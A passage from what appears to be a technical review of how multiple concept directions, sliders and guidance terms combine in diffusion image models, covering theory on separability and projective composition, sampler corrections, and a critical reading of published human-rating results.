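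where I leaves a vector unchanged. To repaint the mathematician in the Fauvist style, for example, the style part comes from a prompt that names Fauvism and everything else comes from the original prompt. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the result as usual. For style edits, Wang and colleagues use the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps, which helps to preserve the content.

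For a concept with two values, the subspace is a single line along d = ε(a woman) − ε(a man), and the formula becomes

edited prediction = ε(original) + d × [d · (ε(new) − ε(original))] / (d · d)

The edit is still an addition, but its size depends on how far apart the original and new predictions are along d. If they already match along d, nothing changes. Repeating the same replacement at one step has no further effect, whereas adding the same semantic guidance term twice doubles the change to the prediction.

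Concept algebra has no separate strength setting, but a user can choose an intermediate value by blending predictions. Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" and used the sex part of the result. The model then drew androgynous nurses. When they used the neutral prompt "a person" to edit a portrait of a mathematician, the model produced both men and women, although the original prompt had almost always produced men.

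The number of spanning prompts depends on the concept. Wang and colleagues show that a concept with L possible values needs a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions, so two prompts are enough for a binary concept. Some complex concepts need fewer dimensions than this limit. If a style consisted of colour, brushwork and texture, each with four possible values and its own separate effect on the image, the 64 possible styles would need at most nine dimensions.

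A mask is also a projection, since it keeps some entries and sets the others to zero. Wang and colleagues use one to place a particular toy in front of the Eiffel Tower. The difference between the predictions for "a toy" and "a soccer ball" marks the area of the main object. They use a model trained on photographs of the toy inside that area and the original model outside it. This avoids copying the carpet in those photographs into the new scene.

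### Why the order of replacements can matter

Wang and colleagues edit one concept at a time. A user could try to edit two by making one replacement after the other at each denoising step, but the result can depend on the order.

Suppose a noise prediction has only two entries and starts at (0, 0). The age subspace lies along (1, 0) and the smile subspace lies along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. The new prompts require a value of 10 along each.

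Replacing the age part first moves the prediction to (10, 0). Its value along the smile direction is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the smile replacement adds 4 units in that direction and gives (12.4, 3.2). This has the correct smile value of 10, but its age value has risen from 10 to 12.4. In the opposite order, the smile replacement gives (6, 8) and the age replacement then gives (10, 8), which has the correct age value but a smile value of 12.4.

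| Method | Result | Age value | Smile value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace age, then smile | (12.4, 3.2) | 12.4 | 10 |
| Replace smile, then age | (10, 8) | 10 | 12.4 |
| Add the two separate edits | (16, 8) | 16 | 16 |
| Solve for both at once | (10, 5) | 10 | 10 |

The later replacement always reaches its target but changes the result of the earlier one. Simply adding the edits makes their order irrelevant but overshoots both targets. Solving for both values at once works here and would need no extra noise predictions, but it becomes unstable when the two subspaces are nearly parallel.

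If the smile subspace lay along (0, 1), at right angles to age, all four methods would give (10, 10). Unless the subspaces are orthogonal, the order of replacements changes the result for some predictions. Order also matters for replacements through overlapping masks, because the later edit overwrites the earlier one where the masks overlap.

Random directions in a large space are usually nearly orthogonal. Two random directions with 16,384 entries each typically have a cosine of about 0.008, compared with 0.6 in the example, and would produce an overshoot of only 0.08 instead of 2.4. Real concepts are probably less orthogonal because their effects concentrate on the same parts of the image, which is also why their masks overlap more than random ones.

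### Concept sliders without training

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) computes, during generation, the target that Gandikota and colleagues used to train concept sliders. For the first k steps (15 of 50 in the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4), the model follows only the base prompt, such as "a realistic image of a person". After that, the method adds the difference between the predictions for two opposing prompts, such as a smiling and a frowning person, multiplied by a strength η. Unlike semantic guidance, FreeSliders keeps the whole difference instead of only its largest entries. It relies on the subtraction to cancel what the two prompts share.

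In a test of individual sliders on ten attributes, FreeSliders, which needs no training, changed the picture less than Concept Sliders did, with an average LPIPS of 0.018 compared with 0.062. The range of each attribute, measured with CLIP, was also slightly wider (2.85 compared with 2.54).

Ezra and colleagues also propose a way to find the point at which a slider saturates, meaning that more strength no longer produces a useful change. CLIP alignment alone is unreliable for this, because a degraded image can still score highly. They therefore divide it by the perceptual distance from the unedited image:

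r(η) = CLIP alignment with the attribute / LPIPS distance from the original

The program tries strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and selects the largest one for which r stays above a threshold, normally 1. It does the same for negative strengths. It then fits a curve relating strength to alignment and spaces the slider's settings so that equal movements produce roughly equal visible changes. In the paper's "smiling" example, the slider saturates at a strength of 8, far outside the usual test range of −3 to 3.

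This calibration improved the overall score, which combines range, preservation and smoothness, from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders and from 2.26 to 3.11 for Concept Sliders. But testing 13 strengths on 30 samples requires 390 images for each attribute and took 31 minutes, longer than the 22 minutes needed to train a Concept Slider.

The saturation point applies to one slider on its own, and two sliders that are each at their limit may be too strong together. The paper illustrates stacking with only one pair, age and smile. Testing every combination of strengths would soon become impractical, because seven strengths per slider give 49 combinations for two sliders and 2,401 for four.

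### Model evaluations per step

These methods avoid training by running the network more often during generation. The table lists the number of noise predictions per step when all n edits are active. Trained sliders are assumed to use ordinary classifier-free guidance, which takes two predictions. Concept algebra edits are assumed to use binary concepts, each with two spanning prompts and one new prompt. The counts for stacked FreeSliders and concept algebra edits are extrapolated from the published single-edit procedures.

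| Method | Predictions for n edits | 1 edit | 4 edits | 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained concept sliders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Composable Diffusion | n + 1 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| Semantic guidance | n + 2 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| FreeSliders | 2n + 2 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Concept algebra, binary concepts | 3n + 2 | 5 | 14 | 62 |

Over 50 steps, a stack of 20 semantic guidance edits would need about 1,100 predictions, compared with 100 for 20 trained sliders. Concept algebra can need many more for a complex concept. The style edit with 28 spanning prompts takes 31 predictions per step on its own, and Wang and colleagues call the method "somewhat burdensome computationally". Reusing a spanning prompt as the new prompt would save one prediction per concept. The attention masks in *LEDITS++* need no extra predictions, because the program reads them from network runs it already performs for the edits.

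Generation time may rise more slowly than these counts because a graphics processor with enough memory can compute several predictions in parallel. In Ezra and colleagues' tests, generation took 9.5 seconds with one FreeSlider and 6.5 seconds with a trained Concept Slider. The trained slider would therefore save three seconds per image and make up for its 22 minutes of training after about 440 images.

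## What theory says about when added directions compose

Stacking adds the effects of several directions. Researchers have worked out conditions under which this gives exactly the images a user wants. Real images rarely meet these conditions fully, and how they fall short helps explain why some combinations fail.

The theory concerns scores, so it applies most directly to methods that add noise predictions. It applies less directly to concept sliders, because each slider is trained to match a sum of noise predictions. But adding the sliders' weights introduces further interactions that the theory does not cover.

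### Causal separability

Wang and colleagues prove that the score splits into one part for each concept if the concepts are causally separable, meaning that each concept shapes its own part of the image regardless of the values of the others. In a picture of a field, for example, the weather and the crop are causally separable if the weather changes only the sky and the crop changes only the ground. They are no longer separable if snow settles on the crop, because the crop's appearance then depends on the weather.

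Formally, let z and w be the values of the two concepts and Y the image. Causal separability requires three quantities, Y_Z, Y_W and ξ, such that

Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ)

P(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ | z, w) = P(Y_Z | z) × P(Y_W | w) × P(ξ)

Here ξ is everything that neither concept affects, and g assembles the three parts into an image. The function g must be differentiable and invertible, so that the image determines all three parts.

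The proof takes a few lines. Rewriting the image's probability in terms of its parts introduces a factor D(Y), which depends on g but not on z or w:

P(Y | z, w) = P(Y_Z | z) × P(Y_W | w) × P(ξ) × D(Y)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient turns the sum into scores:

score(z, w) = S_Z(z) + S_W(w) + S₀

S₀ comes from ξ and D, so it is the same for all values of the concepts. Subtracting the score for some reference values z₀ and w₀ removes it and leaves the centred score:

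score(z, w) − score(z₀, w₀) = [S_Z(z) − S_Z(z₀)] + [S_W(w) − S_W(w₀)]

Each bracket depends on only one concept. The result also holds for prompts that don't specify a concept, as "a person" doesn't specify sex, if the two concepts vary independently. By the same argument, each additional concept adds one bracket.

The brackets need not be at right angles, because g can be any smooth invertible function. Even causally separable concepts can therefore behave like the age and smile subspaces in the earlier example, which were 53 degrees apart and gave different results depending on the order of replacements.

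Wang and colleagues use species and sex to show how the condition can fail. Male deer usually have antlers and men do not, so "male" has no visual form common to both species, and no sex direction is independent of species. To test this, they computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and used it to edit a portrait of a nurse. The edit did not make the nurse male. A direction computed from "a man" and "a woman" had successfully produced androgynous nurses, so the failure probably came from the deer direction.

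Many ordinary combinations break the condition to some degree. Age and smile, for example, are not strictly separable because they jointly determine a face's wrinkles. Under the theorem, the split is exact when the condition holds, but the theorem gives no estimate of the error when the condition holds only approximately.

The condition must also hold at every noise level, because the model works with noisy images until the last step. Two concepts can be separable in clean images but not once noise is added.

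### What counts as a correct combination

Suppose a user has one model of a particular dog and another of oil paintings, and wants oil paintings of the dog. Multiplying the two models' probabilities would not help, because the product is zero both for photographs of the dog, which are impossible under the painting model, and for oil paintings of the dog, which are impossible under the dog model.

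*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) defines success feature by feature instead. For each distribution P_i, the user chooses a function Π_i that extracts the feature to keep, such as the content of the dog pictures or the style of the paintings. A new distribution is a projective composition if, for every i, the feature Π_i(x) has the same distribution in the new images as it has under P_i. The new images can be ones that no single model would produce. For some choices of features, no projective composition exists.

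The usual way to aim for this result starts from a baseline distribution P_b and multiplies in the change that each of the k distributions makes to it:

P(x) ∝ P_b(x) × [P₁(x) / P_b(x)] × … × [P_k(x) / P_b(x)]

score = score_b + Σ [score_i − score_b]

If the baseline is the model's output without a prompt, this is Composable Diffusion with every weight set to 1.

Bradley and colleagues prove that the formula gives a projective composition under a condition they call Factorized Conditionals. The pixels must divide into separate regions, one for each distribution, with any remaining pixels as background. Distribution i may differ from the baseline only in region i, and what appears there must be independent of the rest of the image. The regions must also be independent of one another in the baseline. Everything outside region i then cancels in the ratio P_i / P_b, so multiplying the baseline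 by all the ratios replaces its distribution over each region i with that of P_i. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the condition still holds at every noise level and, with perfect scores, an ordinary sampler produces the correct images. The proof works for any number of regions.

Orthogonality is necessary but not sufficient for this condition. For example, suppose both eyes always have the same colour in the baseline images. In clean images, a "blue left eye" direction could change only the left eye and a "brown right eye" direction only the right, so the two would be orthogonal. Combining them would still fail, because the baseline gives almost no probability to a face with one blue eye and one brown eye.

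### Why the baseline matters

Bradley and colleagues tested the formula on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes. They combined up to nine distributions, each of which placed an object at a different location.

| Images in each distribution | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed location | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then degrades |
| One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Fails, often producing no objects |
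| One object at a fixed location and 0–4 elsewhere | 1–5 objects at random locations | Can produce more than five objects, with artefacts at high counts |

The first two experiments combine the same distributions and differ only in the baseline. A simplified example from the paper explains why asking for many objects can produce none. The example represents an image as n numbers, one for each location, with 1 for an object and 0 for no object. Distribution i has a 1 at location i and 0 everywhere else, plus some noise. The single-object baseline is the average of these n distributions.

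Consider images with the same value α at every location. All n distributions give such an image the same probability, and so does the baseline, which is their average. Every ratio P_i / P_b is therefore 1, leaving only the baseline. Among these images, the most probable under the baseline has α = 1/n, because baseline images contain one object in total. With nine locations, that is 0.11 at each, much closer to an empty scene than to nine objects. With an empty baseline, the same calculation gives α = 1, so every object appears.

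Prompt-based methods usually take the unprompted model as their baseline. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this often works because ordinary pictures contain many objects. If the objects in training images appear independently, requiring one more barely changes the rest of the scene, so the unprompted distribution is close to a suitable baseline. In their simplified setting, each of n objects appears independently with probability q, and using the unprompted distribution gives an average squared relative error of (1 − q) / (nq). If q is 0.3, the error is 0.26 for nine possible objects and 0.023 for a hundred.

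Concept sliders subtract the prediction for an opposing prompt, such as "young person" from "old person", instead of the unprompted prediction. The theorem does not cover this case directly, but it suggests why the choice could help. The two prompts agree on most of the image, so their difference should leave more of it unchanged.

### More objects than the training images contained

Combining single-object models into a scene with several objects is an example of length generalisation, which means producing more objects than any training image contained. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) later studied whether a single model can generalise this way without adding scores. The models received a set of locations and had to place an object at each. The table gives the largest number of objects at which each model still succeeded at least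 some of the time.

| How the model receives locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one random object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one random object, with locality built in | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first three designs used the same architecture, so their different limits came from how the models received the locations. Bradley traced the difference to locality, meaning that in the successful model, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. Bradley also proved that a score with the right local dependencies is equivalent to a projective composition. Building locality into the network raised one model's limit from two objects to nine with the same training images, which is strong evidence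 that locality was a cause of success in these simple scenes.

SDXL does not show the same locality. Bradley gave it a prompt that placed a horse between a dog and a cat, and measured how much each word affected the score at different places in the image. The words had nearly the same influence everywhere, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right positions.

### Concepts that cover the whole image

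An attribute such as "oil painting" changes every pixel, so it cannot be confined to its own region of the image. Bradley and colleagues extend their result to such concepts by considering separate features instead of separate pixels. If some smooth, invertible transformation turns images into features that meet the condition, the formula describes the correct combined distribution, even if users do not know the transformation.

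This result is weaker than the one for pixels because it does not guarantee that a diffusion sampler can produce the distribution. That guarantee extends only to transformations that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations, because diffusion adds noise to the pixels, and a transformation that stretches or skews the image can make this noise correlated across features.

A small experiment with coloured squares shows how this can fail. Red, green and blue, which use different colour channels, combined correctly. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so it overlaps with red. When Bradley and colleagues combined red and yellow, they got a single yellow square instead of one square of each colour. In a similar test with CLEVR objects, more sophisticated samplers also failed to combine overlapping colours.

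Bradley looked for separate features inside SDXL by measuring how 24 prompts changed the network's activations at the start of denoising. The prompts named animals, art styles, foods and accessories. If the categories were fully separate, changes for prompts from different categories would have a cosine similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.27–0.33 between categories and 0.41–0.47 within them. SDXL therefore separates an animal from an art style better than it separates two animals, but only partly. This fits the examples from Bradley and colleagues, in which SDXL successfully combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse".

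### The sampling problem

Even when the formula describes the right images, adding scores at each denoising step may not produce them. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, explain that the correct procedure would multiply the clean distributions and then add noise to the product. In practice, the scores being added come from distributions that are already noisy, which amounts to adding noise before multiplying and generally gives a different result. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes the same point about averaging the scores of several models.

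Adding the scores of two noised distributions can give the wrong score for their noised product. For example, the product of two bell curves, each centred on 0 with variance 1, is a bell curve with variance 0.5. Adding noise with variance 1 raises the variance to 1.5, so the correct score at x = 1 is −1/1.5, or about −0.67. Adding the noise to each curve first instead gives each a variance of 2 and a score of −0.5 at x = 1. These scores add up to −1, which is 50% too strong.

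The discrepancy disappears at zero noise, but by then the image has largely formed. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) calculate its effect on the final result for an equal-weight blend of two bell curves. If the curves have variances of 0.1 and 10, the blend should have a variance of about 0.2, but a standard deterministic sampler produces a variance of 1.

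### Corrected samplers

Du and colleagues correct the error with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps. At each noise level, their program takes several extra steps using the summed score before it reduces the noise. These steps move the image toward a sample from the distribution that the summed score describes, which at zero noise is the product the user wanted.

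They tested the approach on CLEVR by asking for shapes at one to five locations. A classifier checked whether every shape was in the right place.

| Sampler | 1 location | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 70.8% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| MCMC with the same type of model | 79.1% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Best MCMC method, with a model that also computes probabilities | 91.6% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 72.7% |

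The corrected samplers did better at every count, but accuracy still fell as the number of locations rose. Du and colleagues conclude that the sampler, not the model, causes the failures they studied. However, their training images contained up to five shapes, so the test did not require more objects than appeared in training. The more elaborate samplers can take five times as long as ordinary denoising, and the models that compute probabilities need twice the memory and computation.

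Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, instead generate many candidate images in parallel. Each candidate has a weight that tracks the difference between the sampler's distribution and the intended one. The sampler regularly copies candidates with high weights and discards those with low weights.

The formula for these weights shows when a correction is needed. For a product of two models, the weight changes at a rate proportional to the inner product of their scores. Applying the same derivation to k directions added to a common baseline gives

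rate of change ∝ Σ_{i<j} d_i · d_j

where d_i is the difference between score i and the baseline score, and the sum includes every pair of directions. If the directions are orthogonal at every noise level, the sum is zero and ordinary sampling needs no correction. Overlapping directions generally need one, and the number of terms grows with the number of pairs.

A single strong direction can cause the same problem. For classifier-free guidance with scale s, the rate is proportional to s(s − 1), which is 0 at s = 1 and 48.75 at s = 7.5, a common setting for SDXL.

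Skreta and colleagues tried their method on SDXL with eight prompts that each asked for two objects in different colours. Ordinary guidance scored 0.16 on GenEval, an automatic test of objects and colours, and the corrected versions scored 0.27 and 0.28. The guidance scale was 7.5 for the ordinary method and 5.5 for the corrected ones, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. The correction also took a lot of computation. Repeated copying made the candidates in a batch nearly identical, so one version generated 64 candidates for every image it kept.

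*CMAD* (2026) avoids sampling from the product during denoising and treats the combination as a problem in optimal control.

### When the model's scores are wrong

Better sampling cannot correct errors in the scores. Soiffer and colleagues separated sampling errors from score errors by comparing trained models with exact scores, which they could calculate for simple two-dimensional distributions. They varied whether the two changes acted on separate coordinates and whether the training data covered the combined result. The table gives the distance between the generated and correct distributions. The corrected runs used Skreta and colleagues' method with 256 candidates, and the trained models used 10,000 training samples.

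| Changes | Combination covered by training data? | Trained model | Trained model, corrected | Exact scores | Exact scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Yes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Overlapping | Yes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Separate | No | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Overlapping | No | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The correction removed most of the error from overlapping changes when the scores were exact, but made the result much worse with a trained model and an unfamiliar combination. The weights depend on the model's scores, so errors in those scores partly determined which candidates the program selected.

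Generated pictures of rooms showed a similar pattern. A couch and a painting usually occupy separate parts of a room, while a couch and a coffee table have to share floor space. When the two objects often appeared together in the training images, the correction helped the model include both. When they appeared together in only about 2% of the images, the model occasionally produced a couch with a painting but never a couch with a coffee table, and the correction tended to distort the pictures further.

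This qualifies Du and colleagues' conclusion. The sampler can be the main problem for familiar combinations, but the model's own errors can matter more for unfamiliar ones. Large combinations are especially likely to be unfamiliar. If ten attributes each appeared independently in 10% of training pictures, all ten would appear together in only one picture in ten billion.

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some of these settings, no change to the sampling procedure alone can efficiently produce the right images. Their evidence comes from small models with standard training, and they suggest that models that learn a compressed representation may combine concepts better. SDXL is such a model, so combining concepts in it may be easier than these results imply.

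### A toy calculation with fifty directions

Small overlaps between directions can matter in a large stack. Suppose a stack has 50 directions of length 1, and each raises its own attribute by 1 unit. If the directions are orthogonal, their sum has length √50, or about 7.1, and every attribute rises by exactly 1.

Now suppose every pair has a cosine of 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so the combined length is

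√(50 + 2 × 1,225 × 0.1) = √295 ≈ 17.2

Each attribute still receives 1 unit from its own direction, plus 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 units from the others, so a user who asked for a slight smile would get nearly six times the intended change.

This assumes that all the overlaps have the same sign. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the other 49 directions typically contribute about √49 × 0.1 = 0.7 units, either up or down. Real stacks probably fall between these cases. For example, grey hair, wrinkles and a stoop are all associated with age, so their overlaps are likely to reinforce one another when a user combines them.

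Bradley's average of about 0.3 between categories in SDXL would give much larger overlaps, 14.7 units with matching signs and about 2.1 with random signs. That average probably overstates the overlap between sliders. Bradley compared each prompt with no prompt, so the measured changes may share a component that comes from having any prompt. Subtracting opposing prompts should remove much of that component.

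If the effects simply add, a user can compensate for known overlaps. In the example with matching signs, reducing every strength from 1 to 0.17 would raise each attribute by exactly 1 unit. This becomes harder when directions also interact:

change in an attribute = Σ α_i a_i + Σ_{i<j} α_i α_j b_ij + …

Here α_i is the strength of direction i, a_i is its effect on the attribute when applied alone, and b_ij is the extra effect when directions i and j are both active. For each attribute, fifty sliders have 1,225 pairwise terms and 19,600 possible three-way terms. If all strengths are 1 and every pairwise term is 0.01, the pairwise terms add 12.25 units. If they have the same size but random signs, they typically add or subtract only 0.35. *Measured Sliders* measured departures from simple addition for pairs and triples, but predicting the result for fifty sliders would also require knowing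 how much the interactions cancel out.

None of these results gives a fixed maximum number of directions. Even in the toy model without interactions, the limit depends heavily on how much the directions overlap. The table shows how many a user could stack before the other directions typically changed an attribute by more than half a unit.

| Cosine between each pair | Matching signs | Random signs |
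|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 2,501 |

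## What demonstrations and human ratings show

How many directions can be combined depends on how much they overlap. Theory does not predict the limit for real sliders, so it has to be found by combining attributes and looking at the results. Three research teams published early evidence of this kind in 2023, using example images and human raters. They used versions of Stable Diffusion that are now old, so their success rates may not hold for newer models.

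### The fifty-slider claim

Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 preprint states that more than 50 different sliders can be combined "without degrading output quality". Their evidence is a figure in which each row adds sliders from left to right, with up to 50 applied together. The sliders come from text prompts, pairs of images and units inside StyleGAN, which are all three of the team's sources. Two more sequences in the appendix add one slider at a time and stop at ten.

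The preprint does not report how image quality or the strength of any attribute changes as sliders are added. The team already had suitable measures from testing single sliders on 2,500 images per concept and trying 15 sliders at 12 strengths each. Repeating those tests on stacks of 5, 10 and 50 sliders would have shown where the results began to worsen.

In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Gandikota and colleagues mention slider compositions but no measurements of larger stacks. They still describe the 50-slider examples as qualitative on the project page for that version.

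The examples show that some large stacks work, which was not certain, since 50 simultaneous changes to a model's weights could have ruined every image. But a few sequences are not enough to estimate how often stacks work. If half of all ten-slider stacks failed, two stacks chosen at random would still both succeed a quarter of the time. Researchers also naturally choose good examples for their figures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of stacks fail, a team would need to test about 100 random stacks without any failures.

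Each picture uses only one set of slider strengths, so it cannot show how far a user could raise them. Comparing neighbouring pictures shows what the newest slider changed, but it is harder to tell whether the earlier attributes survive. To check that the third slider in a stack of 50 still has an effect, a researcher would have to remove it and regenerate the image with the other 49. Doing this for every slider would take 50 extra images per stack.

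Even the two-slider examples show side effects. Gandikota and colleagues combine a "cooked" slider with a "fine dining" slider and note that the "fine dining" slider also makes the portions smaller. Their "delightful" weather slider sometimes adds festive decorations. A user may welcome such changes in a single edit, but they become a problem if another slider is meant to control portion size or decorations.

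Examples can also support the opposite conclusion. In *CompSlider*, Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025) use images made at a fixed smile value to illustrate entanglement in the 2023 sliders. Both sets of examples can be genuine, because some combinations of sliders may work well while others fail.

### Ratings of sliders that repair images

Gandikota and colleagues used human raters only for single sliders. They trained one slider to fix badly drawn hands, then generated 150 images with it and 150 without it from the same prompts and starting noise. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of the ordinary SDXL images and 22% of the images made with the slider.

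A second slider, called "repair", targets distorted objects and other common flaws. The team showed raters pairs of images, with and without the slider, and asked which was more realistic. To discourage careless answers, they also asked for a reason and discarded generic ones. Raters chose the repaired image about 80% of the time.

These results complicate the claim about output quality. If a slider can remove flaws, it can also hide damage from other sliders. The output of a stack that includes a repair slider might look as good as the original image even though several other sliders in the stack degrade it. Testing the same stack with and without the repair slider would reveal the hidden damage.

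### What people who stack adapters report

Hobbyists also stack low-rank adapters, often ones that other people have trained. *Bringing It Up to Twelve! Going Deep Into Quality*, an article on the model-sharing site Civitai, describes one adapter maker's experience, mainly with models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It gives the adapter strengths that worked for its author but includes no controlled comparison.

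| Adapters combined | Strength of each | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65–0.7 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 3 | About 0.5 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3–0.35 | 1.2–1.4 |
| 6 | Various | About 1.5 |

The author lowered the adapters' individual strengths as the stack grew, which kept the total at or below about 1.5. When the total approached 2, the images looked like the output of an overtrained adapter, which the author associates with artefacts and unwanted changes. The author warns that "the whole thing will just collapse" if a user keeps adding adapters, and that some adapters that work well alone become unusable in a stack.

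Most of these stacks combined several adapters of the same person to improve the likeness. Such adapters probably change the model in similar ways, so their strengths add up almost directly. If they were identical, three at a strength of 0.5 would have the same effect as one at 1.5. If their weight changes were equal in size but at right angles to each other, the combined change would be only √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87, times the size of one adapter's change at full strength.

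A total of 1.5 is therefore not a general limit. Suppose a model could tolerate a combined weight change of length 1.5, and a user wanted to stack 50 sliders of length 1. Each slider could have a strength of only 0.03 if they were identical, but about 0.21 if they were all at right angles, so experience with one person's likeness is a poor guide to stacking age, smile and weather sliders.

The author also made room for more adapters by adding a text embedding of the same person at full strength, which allowed the adapters' total strength to drop from about 1.5 to 0.6. This suggests that the limit depends partly on how much a user changes the weights, and that a user may be able to combine more directions if some of them act on the text instead. But the article includes no test of this with unrelated attributes.

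### Four facial edits at once

*SEGA* offers firmer evidence because its team counted successes. They generated 250 faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used semantic guidance to edit ten attributes, such as glasses, hats and beards. They first tried to label the results with an automatic classifier that was more than 95% accurate on real photographs, but on the generated faces it was less than 20% accurate for some attributes. They therefore hired human raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

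For each image and attribute, three people answered a question such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or cannot tell. An answer counted as agreed if at least two people gave it. Each batch of 25 questions also contained three real photographs with known answers, and the team discarded the batch if a rater got any of those wrong. Single edits that added or changed an attribute succeeded 95.0% of the time, and edits that removed one succeeded 92.1%.

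The team then tested two sets of four simultaneous edits. They counted only faces that originally had none of the requested attributes, which left 55 faces for one set and 45 for the other. The last column below is the product of the four separate success rates, which is the joint success rate we would expect if the edits failed independently.

| Four edits | Faces | Separate success rates | All four present | Expected |
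|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, smile, curls, beard | 55 | 100%, 96.4%, 98.2%, 100% | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| No smile, makeup, hat, female | 45 | 97.8%, 97.6%, 88.6%, 100% | 75.6% | 84.6% |

The shortfalls of 4 and 9 percentage points are too large to be explained by edits tending to fail together or disturb one another. In the first set, 3.6% of images lack a smile and 1.8% lack curls. Even if no image lacks both, only 5.4% lack an attribute, so at least 94.6% must have all four. The same calculation gives a minimum of 84.0% for the second set. Both reported joint rates are below these minimums, so the separate and joint rates cannot all come from the same images.

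Images without rater agreement are a likely cause of the mismatch between the separate and joint rates. The team left such images out of the success rates for single edits. If they also left them out of the separate rates here but counted them as failures in the joint rates, the numbers nearly match. In the second set, the separate rates fit 44 successes out of 45 for removing the smile, 41 out of 42 for makeup and 39 out of 44 for hats. Out of 45 images, that would leave 1, 4 and 6 with a failed or uncertain attribute. If these are 11 different images, 34 of the 45 remain, which matches the reported 75.6%. The same calculation for the first set gives 50 of 55, or 90.9%, close to the reported 90.7%.

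This explanation is a reconstruction, and it conflicts with the published table, which lists full agreement on makeup and hats. If the explanation is right, independent failures counted the same way would give joint rates of about 91% and 77%, so the reported joint rates would not be evidence of interference.

A better way to look for interference is to compare each attribute's success rate in the stack with its rate when applied alone. *SEGA* describes these rates as similar, and seven of the eight pairs differ by no more than 4 percentage points. The exception is hats, which appeared in 99.0% of images when the hat was the only edit but in 88.6% when the team also removed the smile, added makeup and made the person female. With the likely counts, chance would produce a drop this large in about 1 comparison in 500, so the probability of seeing at least one in eight comparisons is about 2%.

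However, the two hat rates come from different sets of faces, so the drop only suggests interference between the edits. The stacked edits started only from smiling men without makeup or hats, and hats may be harder to add to those faces even without the other edits. Running the single hat edit on the same 45 faces would show whether they are.

The joint success rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. Taken at face value, the results are compatible with true rates of roughly 80–96% for the first set and 61–86% for the second.

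Even if each attribute has a high success rate and none interfere with each other, a large stack could omit at least one attribute from most images. The eight separate rates in the table average 97.3%. If every attribute succeeded that often and independently, a stack of 20 would appear in full in about 58% of images, and a stack of 50 in about 25%. Trained sliders may differ from semantic guidance in this respect.

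The yes-or-no questions also miss partial failures, since a faint smile and a broad smile both count as a success. The reported rates cover only the requested attributes, so they do not show whether an edit also changed the person's apparent age or the background.

Some example images in *SEGA* address these gaps. In one sequence, glasses added at the start remain unchanged as other edits follow. A grid of street scenes varies the number of people along one axis and the number of trees along the other, and each can shrink gradually while the other stays roughly constant. These images are more informative than a single finished stack because they vary one strength at a time. Like the slider sequences, though, they show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

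### Semantic guidance compared with older methods

*SEGA* also compared semantic guidance with three older methods: Composable Diffusion; Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes how words in the prompt affect parts of the image; and a method that optimises combinations of text embeddings. The comparison used one set of random seeds to choose the best settings for each method and another to test it, which reduces the risk of hand-picked results.

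| Task | Semantic guidance | Composable Diffusion | Prompt-to-Prompt | Optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several edits at once | 80% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Small changes | 91% | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| Style transfer | 90% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Removing objects | 30% | 35% | 5% | 0% |

Semantic guidance had its largest lead on multiple edits. The comparison with Composable Diffusion is the most useful, because semantic guidance differs from it mainly by adding masks, warm-up and momentum. Semantic guidance's lead of 80% to 35% suggests that these additions help several edits coexist. The team did not test them separately in this comparison, so it is unclear which matters most.

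The figures for multiple edits could come from as few as 20 images per method, which would mean 16 successes against 7. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The result also depends on the task. Composable Diffusion did slightly better on style transfer and object removal, where an edit often has to change a large area.

The team then asked raters which edited image was more like the original, using only images that both semantic guidance and Composable Diffusion had edited successfully. Raters chose semantic guidance in 83% of cases and Composable Diffusion in 13%. Combined edits can also fail in different ways, depending partly on the method. In the team's examples, Composable Diffusion produced visible artefacts with three or more concepts, while Prompt-to-Prompt tended to ignore some of the requested edits.

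### Why FID improved after editing

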